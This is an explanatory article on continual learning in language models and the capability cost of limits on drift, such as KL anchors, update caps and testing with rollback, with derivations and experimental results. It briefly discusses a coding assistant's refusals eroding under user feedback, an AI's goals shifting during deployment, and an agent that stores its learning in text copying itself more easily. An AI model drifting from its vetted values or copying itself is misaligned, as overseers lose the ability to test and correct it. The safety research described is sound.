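# The capability cost of limiting online learning, and the commercial pressure to loosen the limits

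## Models that learn in use and the limits placed on them

Continual learning is a machine-learning model's ability to keep learning from new experience after its initial training. Most AI models in wide use today lack it. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts and which determine how the model behaves. Once training ends, the developer normally leaves the weights unchanged. A model whose weights kept changing during use could learn new facts, a user's habits or a better way to do a job. It could also drift away from the version its developer had tested, so researchers have proposed limits on how far or how fast such a model may change.

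### The usual cycle, and what changes

A developer first trains a model to predict the text in a very large collection. A further round of training, often by reinforcement learning (the model tries things, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward), turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The developer then freezes the weights, tests the frozen model and releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) emphasizes the freezing most, because it means customers get the same model that testers examined. The saved version that passed the tests is called the vetted checkpoint. The developer may collect user feedback for months after release, but uses it to train a later version, which is tested separately. Most AI systems still stay static after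 release, according to *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026).

A coding assistant, for example, proposes the next few lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. If the developer froze the assistant's weights in January, it has no training data on a library released in March, and it can repeat the same mistake on the same codebase no matter how often the programmer corrects it. Updating the weights after each acceptance or rejection reduces both problems. But by month six, the weights differ from those in month one and from those of the version that passed the tests.

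Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs something close to this assistant, a suggestion model called Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Tab learns from its users. In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. Jackson and colleagues write that most other providers release a new model only every few months. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was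 28% higher.

*A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, an overview from 2026, nevertheless states flatly that no one yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale. Whether Tab is a counterexample depends on what "true" means. Several times a day, Cursor gathers a batch of reactions, trains on it and ships another fixed model, rather than updating Tab's weights with every keystroke. This is as much a very fast version of the ordinary cycle as it is continual learning. The difference matters here because a company can test a fixed checkpoint and go back to it.

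### Why anyone would limit the learning

The plainest reason for limiting online learning is that test results apply to the checkpoint that was tested. In the February 2026 slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan points out that the results may no longer hold once the model changes after release, and that current tests are too expensive to run continually. A model that keeps learning may also adapt to tests that are repeated constantly. How serious these problems are depends partly on the frequency and size of the updates. Chan raises a scenario in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that learns about the business and updates every minute.

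Suppose the coding assistant refuses to write code that exploits a security hole, and users object that they are professionals who need the code for an authorised test. Many of them are telling the truth. If the weights update towards whatever satisfies users, the assistant will refuse a little less often over the months, even with no attacker involved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which sketches this case, adds that the assistant could also learn more about exploits by working with security researchers. Its refusals and its coding skill depend on the same weights, so an update that changes one can also change the other.

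A model's goals could also shift. Subramani, Arike and colleagues discuss this at length in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts. In the third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, they treat learning in use as another stage of training, with the new objective of doing well at whatever job the customer has assigned. By default, nobody selects the events of a working day with the model's values in mind, as developers can when they choose training data. They compare this to how people can become less honest about how they spend their time when rewards follow billable hours. They also expect a model that keeps its conclusions from one task to the next to reflect on conflicts among its goals, and perhaps to revise some of them.

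Much of this is still conjecture. Firmer evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is a little further training given to a finished model. Chan cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety training, and credits Jack Morris with turning OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a raw text predictor by training it on a small web corpus. Both results are good evidence that safety training is easy to weaken. Because both came from training on a chosen dataset, away from live users, they are weaker evidence of how fast this would happen in ordinary use.

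### Anchors, update caps and rollback

An anchor is a penalty or a hard limit on how far the learning model may move from a reference version, usually the vetted checkpoint. In the penalty form, training maximises

reward − β × distance from the reference,

where β is a number the developer picks. A large β holds the model close to the reference, and a β of zero removes the anchor. One way to measure the distance is between the weights themselves. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, does this with a penalty that grows with the square of each weight's movement and that is steeper for the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. The other way is to compare outputs. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post in the sequence by Subramani and colleagues, floats a hard limit of this sort: the learning model writes the text until its accumulated divergence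 from the pre-release checkpoint passes a threshold, and then the checkpoint takes over the writing.

An update cap limits how much the model may change in one update or in a given period, such as a day. For the coding assistant, a cap could prevent any single batch of acceptances and rejections from changing the model by more than a set amount, so that one afternoon of unusual feedback could not change it drastically. A cap on single updates does not limit how much the model can change over many updates.

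Testing before release, with rollback, restricts which updates reach users without restricting the learning. The developer lets a copy of the model learn, tests the copy, and releases it only if it passes. The developer also keeps the earlier version and restores it (the rollback) if the update proves bad. This mostly slows the pace of updates. Holding every checkpoint for a day of testing would turn Cursor's two-hour cycle into a daily one. Rollback depends on somebody noticing that something went wrong, which is easy when the assistant starts producing broken code and much harder when it refuses slightly less often than it did last month.

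### Measuring how far a model has moved

For anchors and caps alike, developers need a number for "how far". A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. For two distributions P and Q over possible outputs x,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise.

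Suppose the coding assistant can do two things with a doubtful request: refuse or comply. The vetted checkpoint refuses 90% of the time. After some months of learning, the assistant refuses 70% of the time. With the checkpoint's probabilities as P,

0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116 nats.

This is the forward KL divergence. The reverse KL divergence puts the learned model's probabilities first:

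0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154 nats.

Forward KL becomes very large if the learning model almost entirely stops doing something the checkpoint did, while reverse KL becomes very large if the model starts doing something the checkpoint almost never did.

An anchor can stop a gradual change that an update cap would allow. Suppose the same fall in refusal rate, from 90% to 70%, happens over twenty updates of one percentage point each. Each update moves the model at most about 0.0005 nats from the previous version, so a cap of 0.001 nats per update would allow all twenty. These distances add up to less than 0.01 nats, but the forward distance from the vetted checkpoint to the final version is 0.116 nats. An anchor with a ceiling of 0.05 nats would have stopped the fall at a refusal rate of 78%. This works only if the reference stays fixed. If the developer moved it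 to the latest version after each update, the anchor would function as an update cap.

KL divergence also rises whether a model improves or declines, so an ordinary KL anchor penalises both. If the checkpoint solves 40% of a set of programming problems and the learned version solves 80%, the forward KL is at least 0.38 nats, more than three times the figure for the lost refusals. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits forward KL into three terms. The first is the two-outcome divergence between the old and new rates of correct answers, and the other two compare how each model spreads its probability among correct answers and among incorrect ones. The paper proposes an anchor that keeps only the comparison among correct answers. It argues that the other terms aren't needed to preserve working solutions and may hinder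 the shift of probability from wrong answers to right ones.

### Stability and plasticity

This conflict is much older than language models. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on mathematical theories of the brain, named it the stability-plasticity dilemma. Plasticity is a model's ability to learn new things, and stability is its ability to retain existing knowledge and behavior. Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, asked how a system achieves "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos".

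In one of Grossberg's examples, an adult's mapping from where an object appears to where the hand should reach seems fixed, but it adapts rapidly when the adult puts on inverting prisms. The capacity for quick change was evidently there all along, so something must normally stop the mapping from changing in response to every signal, meaningful or not. Grossberg argued that a single cell cannot tell a meaningful event from noise, so the answer must lie in how the whole system interacts.

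Grossberg's own answer to the stability-plasticity dilemma was Adaptive Resonance Theory, a model of the brain in which feedback from what the network has already learned protects old memories from new learning. His later paper *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* dates the theory to 1976. Computer scientists mostly know one half of the problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network suddenly loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. In *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2*, Grossberg notes that the dilemma was described before catastrophic forgetting and concerns the balance between stability and plasticity. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) explains that a network with too much plasticity constantly forgets what it has encoded, while one with too much stability cannot encode new data efficiently.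 It adds that researchers had largely studied the two failures in separate fields.

Anchors and update caps make a model more stable, but they are usually expected to reduce its plasticity, or ability to learn new things. The limits that preserve the coding assistant's refusals may also make it slower to learn the library that came out in March. Grossberg's dilemma does not establish how much plasticity is lost for a given gain in stability, so that has to be measured.

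### Bounded updates, and notes instead of weights

Subramani and colleagues call a model's updates bounded if there is a limit to how far the model can drift from the checkpoint its developer tested before release, and unbounded if there is no limit. By this definition, a hard anchor makes updates bounded but a cap on single updates does not, as the example of twenty small steps above shows. A penalty falls in between, since a large enough reward can outweigh it. Subramani and colleagues also distinguish legible updates, whose content a person can read, from inscrutable ones. Both distinctions are matters of degree, and they consider the risks far more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable.

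The updates that are easiest for people to read leave the model's weights unchanged. A frozen model can read notes or documents during use. For example, a chatbot can look up a user's name, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reads a text file, CLAUDE.md, that holds instructions from earlier work. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely frames continual learning as context management, meaning the choice of what text to give the model. Storing what is learned as text makes control much easier because the developer can delete a document that turns out to be harmful, whereas the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights reliably. But an agent that keeps everything it has learned in text files could also copy itself more easily.

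If notes could do everything that weight changes can, limits on weight changes would sacrifice little capability. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says that bounded and legible updates may be enough for most learning on the job. It also quotes Steven Byrnes, who thinks an AI with fixed weights could not invent new fields and build further fields on them for centuries' worth of progress. Byrnes doubts that language models can do this at all. Most of the work that companies want to sell falls somewhere between learning a team's naming conventions, which fit in a text file, and producing centuries of new science.

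The case for limits therefore depends partly on their capability cost, meaning how much worse a learner performs with the limit than without it. It also depends on whether companies would keep a limit that reduced performance while a rival sold a product that learned freely. Subramani and colleagues suspect that a large enough performance gap would push developers towards unbounded updates. The Oxford initiative lists limits on drift among possible rules for regulators.

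## What a limit costs in principle

The capability cost is easiest to calculate for a task with only two outcomes, right and wrong. Suppose the vetted checkpoint solves a type of programming problem with probability q. The model then learns from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, under a penalty-form anchor of strength β. An ideal learner would always be right without the anchor. The anchor lowers the best success rate it can reach to below 100%, and the capability cost is the size of that drop.

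### Ceilings under a penalty

Call the success rate after learning z. Reverse KL splits into three terms in the same way as forward KL: the two-outcome divergence between z and q, and one term each for the spread among right answers and among wrong ones. The reward treats all right answers alike and all wrong answers alike, so changing either spread would add to the penalty and earn nothing. The best policy keeps both spreads as they were. What remains is to choose the z that maximises

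g(z) = z − β [z ln(z/q) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − q))].

The slope of this function is

g′(z) = 1 − β [ln(z/(1 − z)) − ln(q/(1 − q))].

The expression ln(z/(1 − z)) is the logarithm of the odds of success, or the logit of z. At z = q the two logarithms cancel and the slope is 1, so some learning always pays. The slope then falls as z rises, and it reaches zero where

logit z = logit q + 1/β.

The logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) turns a logit back into a probability, so the ceiling is

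z = σ(logit q + 1/β).

Learning can multiply the odds of a right answer by at most e^(1/β). *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives the same result for single answers. The best policy multiplies the checkpoint's probability of each right answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

Forward KL weights the comparison by the checkpoint's probabilities instead. The slope becomes 1 − β(z − q)/(z(1 − z)), and setting it to zero gives the quadratic z² + (β − 1)z − βq = 0. Its positive root is

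z = [1 − β + √((β − 1)² + 4βq)]/2.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) proves both formulas in Theorem 2. The theorem also establishes that, for any β above zero, both ceilings lie strictly between q and 100% and fall towards q as β grows.

At β = 0.2, the multiplier e^(1/β) is e⁵, or about 148. A checkpoint that succeeds 20% of the time has odds of 0.25, which the multiplier raises to 37, a success rate of 97%. A checkpoint that succeeds once in a thousand tries has odds of about 0.001, and the same multiplier raises its success rate only to 13%.

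| Success rate of the vetted checkpoint | Ceiling under reverse KL, β = 0.2 | Ceiling under forward KL, β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% | 91% |
| 20% | 97% | 85% |
| 1% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 80% |

A reverse-KL anchor therefore interferes only a little with improving a skill the checkpoint already has, but a lot with learning a new one. To reach a 90% success rate from 20%, the developer can keep β as high as 0.28, but starting from 0.1%, β can be no higher than 0.11. Compared with reverse KL, forward KL limits a familiar skill more and a new one much less. At β = 0.2, the two have the same ceiling when the checkpoint succeeds about 2.7% of the time.

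Reverse KL most heavily penalises outputs the checkpoint hardly ever produced, and a new skill consists almost entirely of such outputs. Forward KL barely penalises them, but its penalty grows without limit as the probability of the old wrong answers approaches zero. The learner therefore keeps giving those wrong answers a total probability of roughly β, so the last column levels off at 80%.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more general version of that floor. When one strategy earns more reward than all the others, its final share under a forward-KL anchor falls short of 100% by at most β(1 − q) divided by the reward gap. With a gap of 1, β = 0.2 and q = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.2, which agrees with the table. With a gap of 0.5, the maximum shortfall doubles to 0.4. The paper studies how models collapse onto a single strategy, and it treats the bound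 as a failure of forward KL because a large enough reward gap can eliminate nearly everything else the model used to do. For capability, the same bound is good news because it limits how much the anchor can hold back the best strategy.

The formulas apply equally to behaviour the developer wants to keep. Suppose users' reactions give the coding assistant that refuses 90% of doubtful requests a reward of 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. At β = 0.2, a reverse-KL anchor lets compliance rise from 10% to 94%, and a forward-KL anchor lets it rise to 82%. A reverse-KL anchor at this setting would therefore block most of a new skill but hardly any of the loss of refusals. If the checkpoint had complied with only one in a thousand doubtful requests, compliance would rise only to 13%. Reverse KL thus protects a refusal well only if the checkpoint already refused almost every time, which is a rather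 awkward property for a safety measure.

Two design choices can raise the ceiling without lowering β. One is to reward sets of attempts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes the case where k attempts earn a reward if at least one succeeds, and finds that the anchor's effective strength is then β/(k(1 − z)^(k−1)). While the success rate z is low, that is close to β/k, so the anchor is much weaker. With eight attempts, β = 0.2 and a checkpoint that succeeds once in a thousand tries, the ceiling for a single attempt rises from 13% to 24%, and the chance that at least one of the eight works rises from 67% to 89%. This would suit a coding assistant that can run its attempts against automatic tests and show the programmer the one that passes.

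The other choice is to move the reference, but only after testing. Suppose the developer tests the model that has reached 13%, approves it and makes it the new vetted checkpoint. A second round can again multiply the odds by up to 148, which raises the ceiling to 96%. The loss of capability is then a delay of one round of testing rather than permanent. But the second round also allows another 148-fold change in the odds of complying with a doubtful request, so the developer relies on the tests between rounds to catch harmful changes that the anchor allows.

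### A fixed budget of change

A developer may prefer a hard limit of δ nats on how far the model can move from the checkpoint to a penalty for moving. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, notes that under reverse KL the best policy has the same form in both cases. Each limit δ corresponds to the penalty strength at which the best policy moves exactly δ nats.

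A simple bound limits what any budget can buy. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, two distributions that are δ nats apart can differ by at most √(δ/2) in the probability they give to any set of outputs. If scores run from 0 to 1, the average score cannot rise by more than that either:

gain ≤ √(δ/2).

A budget of 0.02 nats therefore allows a gain of at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Doubling the possible gain requires four times the budget. Scores from real reward models often have no upper limit, but Mroueh proves a similar square-root bound for them if extreme scores are rare enough under the reference model. The bound depends on the distribution of scores under that model, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it.

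The bound can also be far above the achievable gain. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, stress that the square root is only an upper limit and derive the exact gain under a reverse-KL penalty, which is β times the sum of the forward and reverse divergences. For right-or-wrong tasks, the difference can be large. With 0.02 nats of divergence, a model that starts at a 50% success rate can gain almost the full 10 points, one that starts at 20% can gain about 8.4, and one that starts at 0.1% can gain 1.1.

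Asking how many nats a target requires makes the price of a new skill clearer. In reverse KL, reaching 90% success takes about

- 0.37 nats from a starting rate of 50%
- 1.1 nats from 20%
- 3.8 nats from 1%
- 5.9 nats from 0.1%.

Once the skill is rare, making it ten times rarer adds about 2.1 nats to the reverse KL, because the main term is 0.9 ln(0.9/q), where q is the skill's starting probability. Forward KL is larger than reverse KL when the skill starts at 50% (0.51 nats) and much smaller when it starts at 0.1% (2.3 nats). It never exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, however rare the skill is.

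The effect of a budget depends on whether it applies to every prompt or to the average over prompts. Mroueh defines it as an average. If questions about a new library make up 1% of the coding assistant's requests, a change of 5.9 nats on each of them adds only 0.059 nats to the average, so a modest budget leaves room for the new skill. But an average doesn't show which prompts changed. Going from refusing 90% of the time to never refusing is a change of 2.3 nats of reverse KL per prompt, so the same 0.059 nats could also allow a total loss of refusals on 2.6% of requests. A per-prompt budget of 2 nats would prevent that total loss, but it would also prevent the assistant from learning the new skill.

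Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to estimate the exact gain from answers sampled from the checkpoint before training, so a developer could forecast how much an anchor would reduce the gain without training the model first. The forecast is weakest for new skills. If the checkpoint succeeds once in a thousand tries, a sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing no success, and the estimator would then predict no gain at any β.

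A developer can also use best-of-N, which leaves the weights alone, samples N answers from the frozen checkpoint and returns the one with the highest score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this method on safety and summarization and found that it came close to the theoretical limit. It is practical for a familiar skill: at a 20% success rate, 11 tries give a better than 90% chance of at least one right answer. At 0.1%, a similar chance takes about 2,300 tries, and a reliable grader has to pick out the right answer every time. For new skills, then, best-of-N mostly replaces a requirement measured in nats with a need for more computation.

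### Update caps and a moving target

An update cap reduces capability mainly through lag, because the model learns the same thing but later. In the simplest mathematical model, the learner is a point on a line, the target is the best point for the current work, and the loss at each update is the distance between them.

Suppose a popular library changes and the target jumps by a distance J, while the cap allows a movement of η per update. The learner needs J/η updates to catch up. Its lag shrinks in a straight line from J to zero, so the accumulated loss is approximately the area of a triangle:

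½ × J × J/η = J²/(2η).

With a jump of J = 1 and a cap of η = 0.05, catching up takes 20 updates and the accumulated loss is about 10. Halving the cap doubles both figures. Doubling the jump doubles the catch-up time but quadruples the loss, so a cap adds the most loss after large, sudden changes.

The length of an update cycle matters as much as the cap. Twenty updates take less than two days on Cursor's two-hour cycle, but nearly three weeks if each checkpoint gets a day of testing. If a developer adds both a cap and a testing delay, their effects multiply.

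If the target keeps moving, but by less than η per update, the learner can stay with it once it has caught up. If the target moves by 0.06 per update and the cap is 0.05, the lag grows by 0.01 each time. After 100 updates the lag is 1 and the accumulated loss is about 50. Both keep growing for as long as the target moves at that speed, so even a small shortfall in the learner's speed can do a lot of damage over time.

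Online learning theory has a general version of this problem. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) studies a learner that must choose a point in each round before seeing its loss. The usual measure of performance is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. A single choice is a poor benchmark when the right answer changes, so the paper also introduces dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a sequence of choices that may move from round to round. The total distance the sequence moves is its path length, P. After one jump of size J, P equals J, and under a steady drift P grows with every round.

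Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, restate Zinkevich's guarantee for gradient descent, the basic method of moving a little downhill on the latest loss. With step size s, the dynamic regret over T rounds is at most

7D²/(4s) + D·P/s + s·T·G²/2,

where D is the width of the region the learner may move in and G is the steepest slope of the losses. No step is longer than s·G, so a small enough step size enforces an update cap. The middle term, path length divided by step size, is the general form of the lag. The last term has no counterpart in the simple model. It grows with the step size, and it arises because each round's loss may point somewhere different, so a learner with long steps overreacts.

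Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and D and G both equal 1. If the target never moves, the best step size is about 0.019, and total regret is guaranteed to be at most 187. If the target moves a total distance of 100, the best step size is 0.14, and the bound rises to about 1,430. A developer who chose 0.019 expecting a fixed target, and kept it when the target moved that far, would have a bound of 5,530, nearly four times as high. These are worst-case limits, not forecasts, but they suggest how much a cap on step size can hurt performance once the target starts moving.

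Some of the lag would occur even without a cap, because an uncapped learner would also fall behind a fast-moving target. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee dynamic regret below the order of √(T(1 + P)), and *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) notes that without some restriction on how the target or the losses change, the average regret per round need not shrink towards zero in the worst case. The capability cost of a cap is therefore only the loss beyond what the best uncapped learner would incur.

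Zhang and colleagues also give a method, Ader, that matches their lower bound. It runs several learners with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. The coding assistant would run slow-learning and fast-learning versions in parallel and shift towards the fast one when a library changes. A strict cap on every update prevents that kind of response.

A limit on total movement would allow a large change in a single update. *Online Convex Optimization with Continuous Switching Constraint* (2021) contrasts limits on the change in each round, known as ramp constraints, with a budget for all movement over the long run. A cap of 0.05 per update allows a total movement of 5 over 100 updates. A total budget of 5 would let the learner move by 1 in a single update, with no lag, and leave 4 for later updates. But one afternoon of unusual feedback could then move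 the model just as far.

### What the models leave out

All these results simplify, and the simplifications don't all push the cost the same way.

The proof of Theorem 2 assumes the learner can set the probability of each answer separately. In a real network, answers share weights, so teaching the model a new library also shifts unrelated outputs. Those shifts use up divergence without earning reward, so reaching a given reward takes more divergence than the formula predicts. Shared weights can also help, because practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on a harder one. In that case, q understates how close the model was to learning the harder problem. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

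Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, perform well below the theoretical limit at the same divergence. The ceilings above are therefore too high for models trained with those methods. Some of the performance lost under an anchor may come from the algorithm, and a better one would reduce that part of the loss.

Theorem 2 also assumes that the anchor and the reward apply to the same prompts, but a developer can apply them to different ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* trains real language models on chat and applies the penalty only to mathematics prompts, so its ceilings do not apply to the chat skill. Anchoring only selected prompts could avoid most of the capability loss if the developer can list in advance the behaviour worth protecting. For the coding assistant, the developer would anchor requests for exploits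 and leave ordinary programming free, but any refusal left off the list would have no direct protection.

Noisy feedback matters most for interpreting the results, because the formulas assume that the reward measures what the developer wants. An accepted suggestion is only a stand-in for good code, since programmers sometimes accept buggy code. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between the results of training on the true reward and training on an imperfect stand-in can widen as the stand-in's errors grow and as the penalty weakens. Loosening an anchor can therefore raise the measured score while the true quality stalls or falls. In that case, the capability cost of the limit is smaller than the formula suggests and can even be negative.

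The comparison may also make the unlimited learner look better than it is, because it assumes a model that learns the rewarded task perfectly and loses nothing else. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training without an anchor can lead to catastrophic forgetting. The lag model assumes that an uncapped learner can keep learning at full speed indefinitely, but real networks can suffer plasticity loss, a decline in their ability to learn new tasks.

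## What limits cost when language models learn new tasks

In experiments on small language models, anchors have reduced new learning by anywhere from nothing to about a fifth. Anchors that reduced it more did not reliably protect old skills better. In the case with the largest reduction, the anchored model also ended up far worse at its old skill than a model trained without an anchor.

### Mathematics first, then chat

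That case comes from the experiments in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, and Nanyang Technological University used three openly available Qwen3 language models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They trained each model on mathematics problems, saved it, and then trained it on everyday chat, with a separate reward model scoring the replies. The saved model was the reference for the anchor, so it corresponds to the vetted checkpoint. Mathematics is the behaviour to preserve, and chat is the new skill.

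Chat rewards and mathematics accuracy have different units, so the researchers rescaled both. On the chat scale, 0 is a model's score before chat training and 100 is its score after chat training with no penalty, so a penalised model that reaches 85 has missed 15% of the available gain. On the mathematics scale, 100 is the accuracy before chat training and 0 is the accuracy after chat training with no penalty. Averaged over three tests, the 1.7B model solved 58.6% of problems before chat training, 35.0% after unpenalised chat training, and 52.1% after chat training with a forward-KL penalty. The penalty therefore prevented about 73% of the loss.

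| Model, and its mathematics accuracy before chat training | Penalty | Chat (rescaled) | Mathematics (rescaled) | Mathematics accuracy after chat training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B, 45.9% | None | 100 | 0 | 4.1% |
| | Reverse KL | 85 | 68 | 34.4% |
| | Forward KL | 93 | 71 | 35.8% |
| | CoKL | 101 | 72 | 36.4% |
| 1.7B, 58.6% | None | 100 | 0 | 35.0% |
| | Reverse KL | 102 | 26 | 41.2% |
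| | Forward KL | 98 | 73 | 52.1% |
| | CoKL | 101 | 75 | 52.5% |
| 4B, 69.8% | None | 100 | 0 | 56.0% |
| | Reverse KL | 78 | −340 | 23.6% |
| | Forward KL | 102 | 45 | 62.3% |
| | CoKL | 104 | 46 | 62.2% |

CoKL, the researchers' own penalty, did not reduce chat performance at any model size. Forward KL lowered it by 7 points on the smallest model and hardly at all on the other two. Reverse KL lowered it by 15 points on the smallest model and 22 on the largest, the 4B model, where mathematics accuracy also fell from 56.0% to 23.6%, less than half of what the unpenalised model kept. That fall is large, but the rescaled figure of −340 exaggerates it. The 4B model lost little mathematics accuracy without a penalty, only 5.5 points on one of the three tests, so the rescaling divides by a small number.

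The comparison may have been unfair to reverse KL on the largest model. The researchers tuned the penalty strengths on the 1.7B model, chose the ones with the best average of chat and mathematics, and reused them at the other two sizes. These were β = 1 for forward KL and β = 0.001 for reverse KL. At β = 0.001, the reverse-KL ceiling from the previous section is practically 100% for any skill the model has ever shown, so the ceiling can't explain a loss of 22 points. Something must have gone wrong in training, but the paper does not identify what.

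The penalty a developer chooses can differ from the one applied in training because of how the software estimates the divergence. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so the software works from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that one estimator, which developers often prefer because it is less noisy, gives biased gradients. The model then moves in a somewhat different direction from the one the true reverse KL would give. Whether this happened in the 4B run is unknown.

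Small differences in the table deserve little weight because the figures have no error ranges and the chat score comes from an imperfect judge. When the researchers had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate replies without seeing the rewards, it agreed with the judge on the better reply in about 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A chat score of 104 is therefore not evidence that an anchor helps a model learn to chat, but the losses of 15 and 22 points are harder to dismiss.

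### What CoKL leaves free

CoKL (correctness-conditioned KL regularization) penalizes changes in how a model divides its right answers among different solutions, but not changes in how often it is right. Suppose the saved model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60%. Algebra then accounts for 75% of its right answers. If further training raises the success rate to 90% and keeps that split, the CoKL penalty is zero, while the ordinary forward KL penalty is 0.75 nats. If the success rate rises to 90% but geometry's share of the right answers falls from 25% to 5%, the CoKL penalty is 0.23 nats.

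The saved model first writes eight answers to each of 512 mathematics problems. A checker marks them, and the researchers discard any problem the model never answered correctly. During chat training, the learning model regularly answers some of the remaining problems. The penalty raises the probability of the saved model's right answers and lowers that of the learning model's right answers. These effects cancel when both models distribute probability over right answers in the same way.

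Most of the retention seems to come from the upward push, which amounts to rehearsing old solutions. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* also tests rehearsal alone, which kept about as much mathematics as CoKL at every model size and scored 95, 98 and 104 on chat. The downward push therefore added about 6 points of chat on the smallest model, 3 on the middle one and almost nothing on the largest. Removing the upward push instead cut the 1.7B model's mathematics score from 75 to 4.

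The penalties also increase computing time. On the smallest model, the first step of chat training took 205 seconds without a penalty and between 293 and 323 seconds with one, partly because the learner had to work through mathematics problems, which have long answers. A company with a fixed computing budget could therefore run fewer updates, even if each update taught the model just as much.

### Which prompts the anchor covers

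All these penalties applied only to mathematics prompts, so they could slow chat learning only indirectly, through the weights that the two skills share. This makes the low costs in the table less surprising. They are the costs of protecting one known skill for which the developer has sample problems and an automatic checker.

An anchor on the new task's own prompts penalises the behaviour the model is supposed to learn. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) tested one on Qwen3-8B in *Towards Continual Learning*. They fine-tuned the model on worked answers in science and in finance, using FinQA, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. They added a reverse-KL penalty to the usual training objective, measured against the original model on those same answers. The table gives accuracy on the new task and the average score on five tests of older abilities, including coding, school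 mathematics and following instructions. The original model averaged 78.0 on those five tests.

| New task | Penalty strength | New-task accuracy | Older abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinQA | 0 | 73.4 | 23.6 |
| FinQA | 0.001 | 73.4 | 23.2 |
| FinQA | 0.01 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| FinQA | 0.1 | 66.0 | 10.6 |
| Science | 0.001 | 81.7 | 62.5 |
| Science | 0.01 | 79.7 | 60.1 |
| Science | 0.1 | 75.9 | 64.3 |

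On FinQA, the weakest penalty changed almost nothing. The strongest cut new-task accuracy by 7.4 points, to below the 70.5 that the model scored before any fine-tuning. Older abilities also fell further, with the coding score dropping from 24.4 to zero. It is unclear why a penalty for moving away from the original model would destroy more of that model's abilities. On science, the strongest penalty reduced new learning by 5.8 points compared with the weakest, and recovered 1.8 points of older ability. The sweep has no science run without a penalty, so the full loss of new learning there is unknown.

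Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, help explain why such an anchor can fail. For scores between 0 and 1, they apply the Pinsker bound from the previous section to forgetting and show that the average score on an old task can fall by at most

√(D/2),

where D is the forward KL between the model before and after learning, measured on the old task's prompts. A small divergence on the new task's prompts gives no such guarantee. A model can stay close to its reference on questions about company accounts and still change a great deal when somebody asks it to write a program.

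Hossen and colleagues also tested whether distance measured on the old task's prompts predicts damage better than the same distance measured on the new task's prompts. They made pairs of tasks share the same trainable component and recorded how much learning the second task hurt performance on the first. In one model, the distance on old prompts correlated moderately with the damage (rank correlation 0.50), while the distance on new prompts had a correlation of −0.24. In a second model, neither was a useful predictor. The experimental support for measuring on old prompts is therefore mixed, although the mathematical argument for it is solid.

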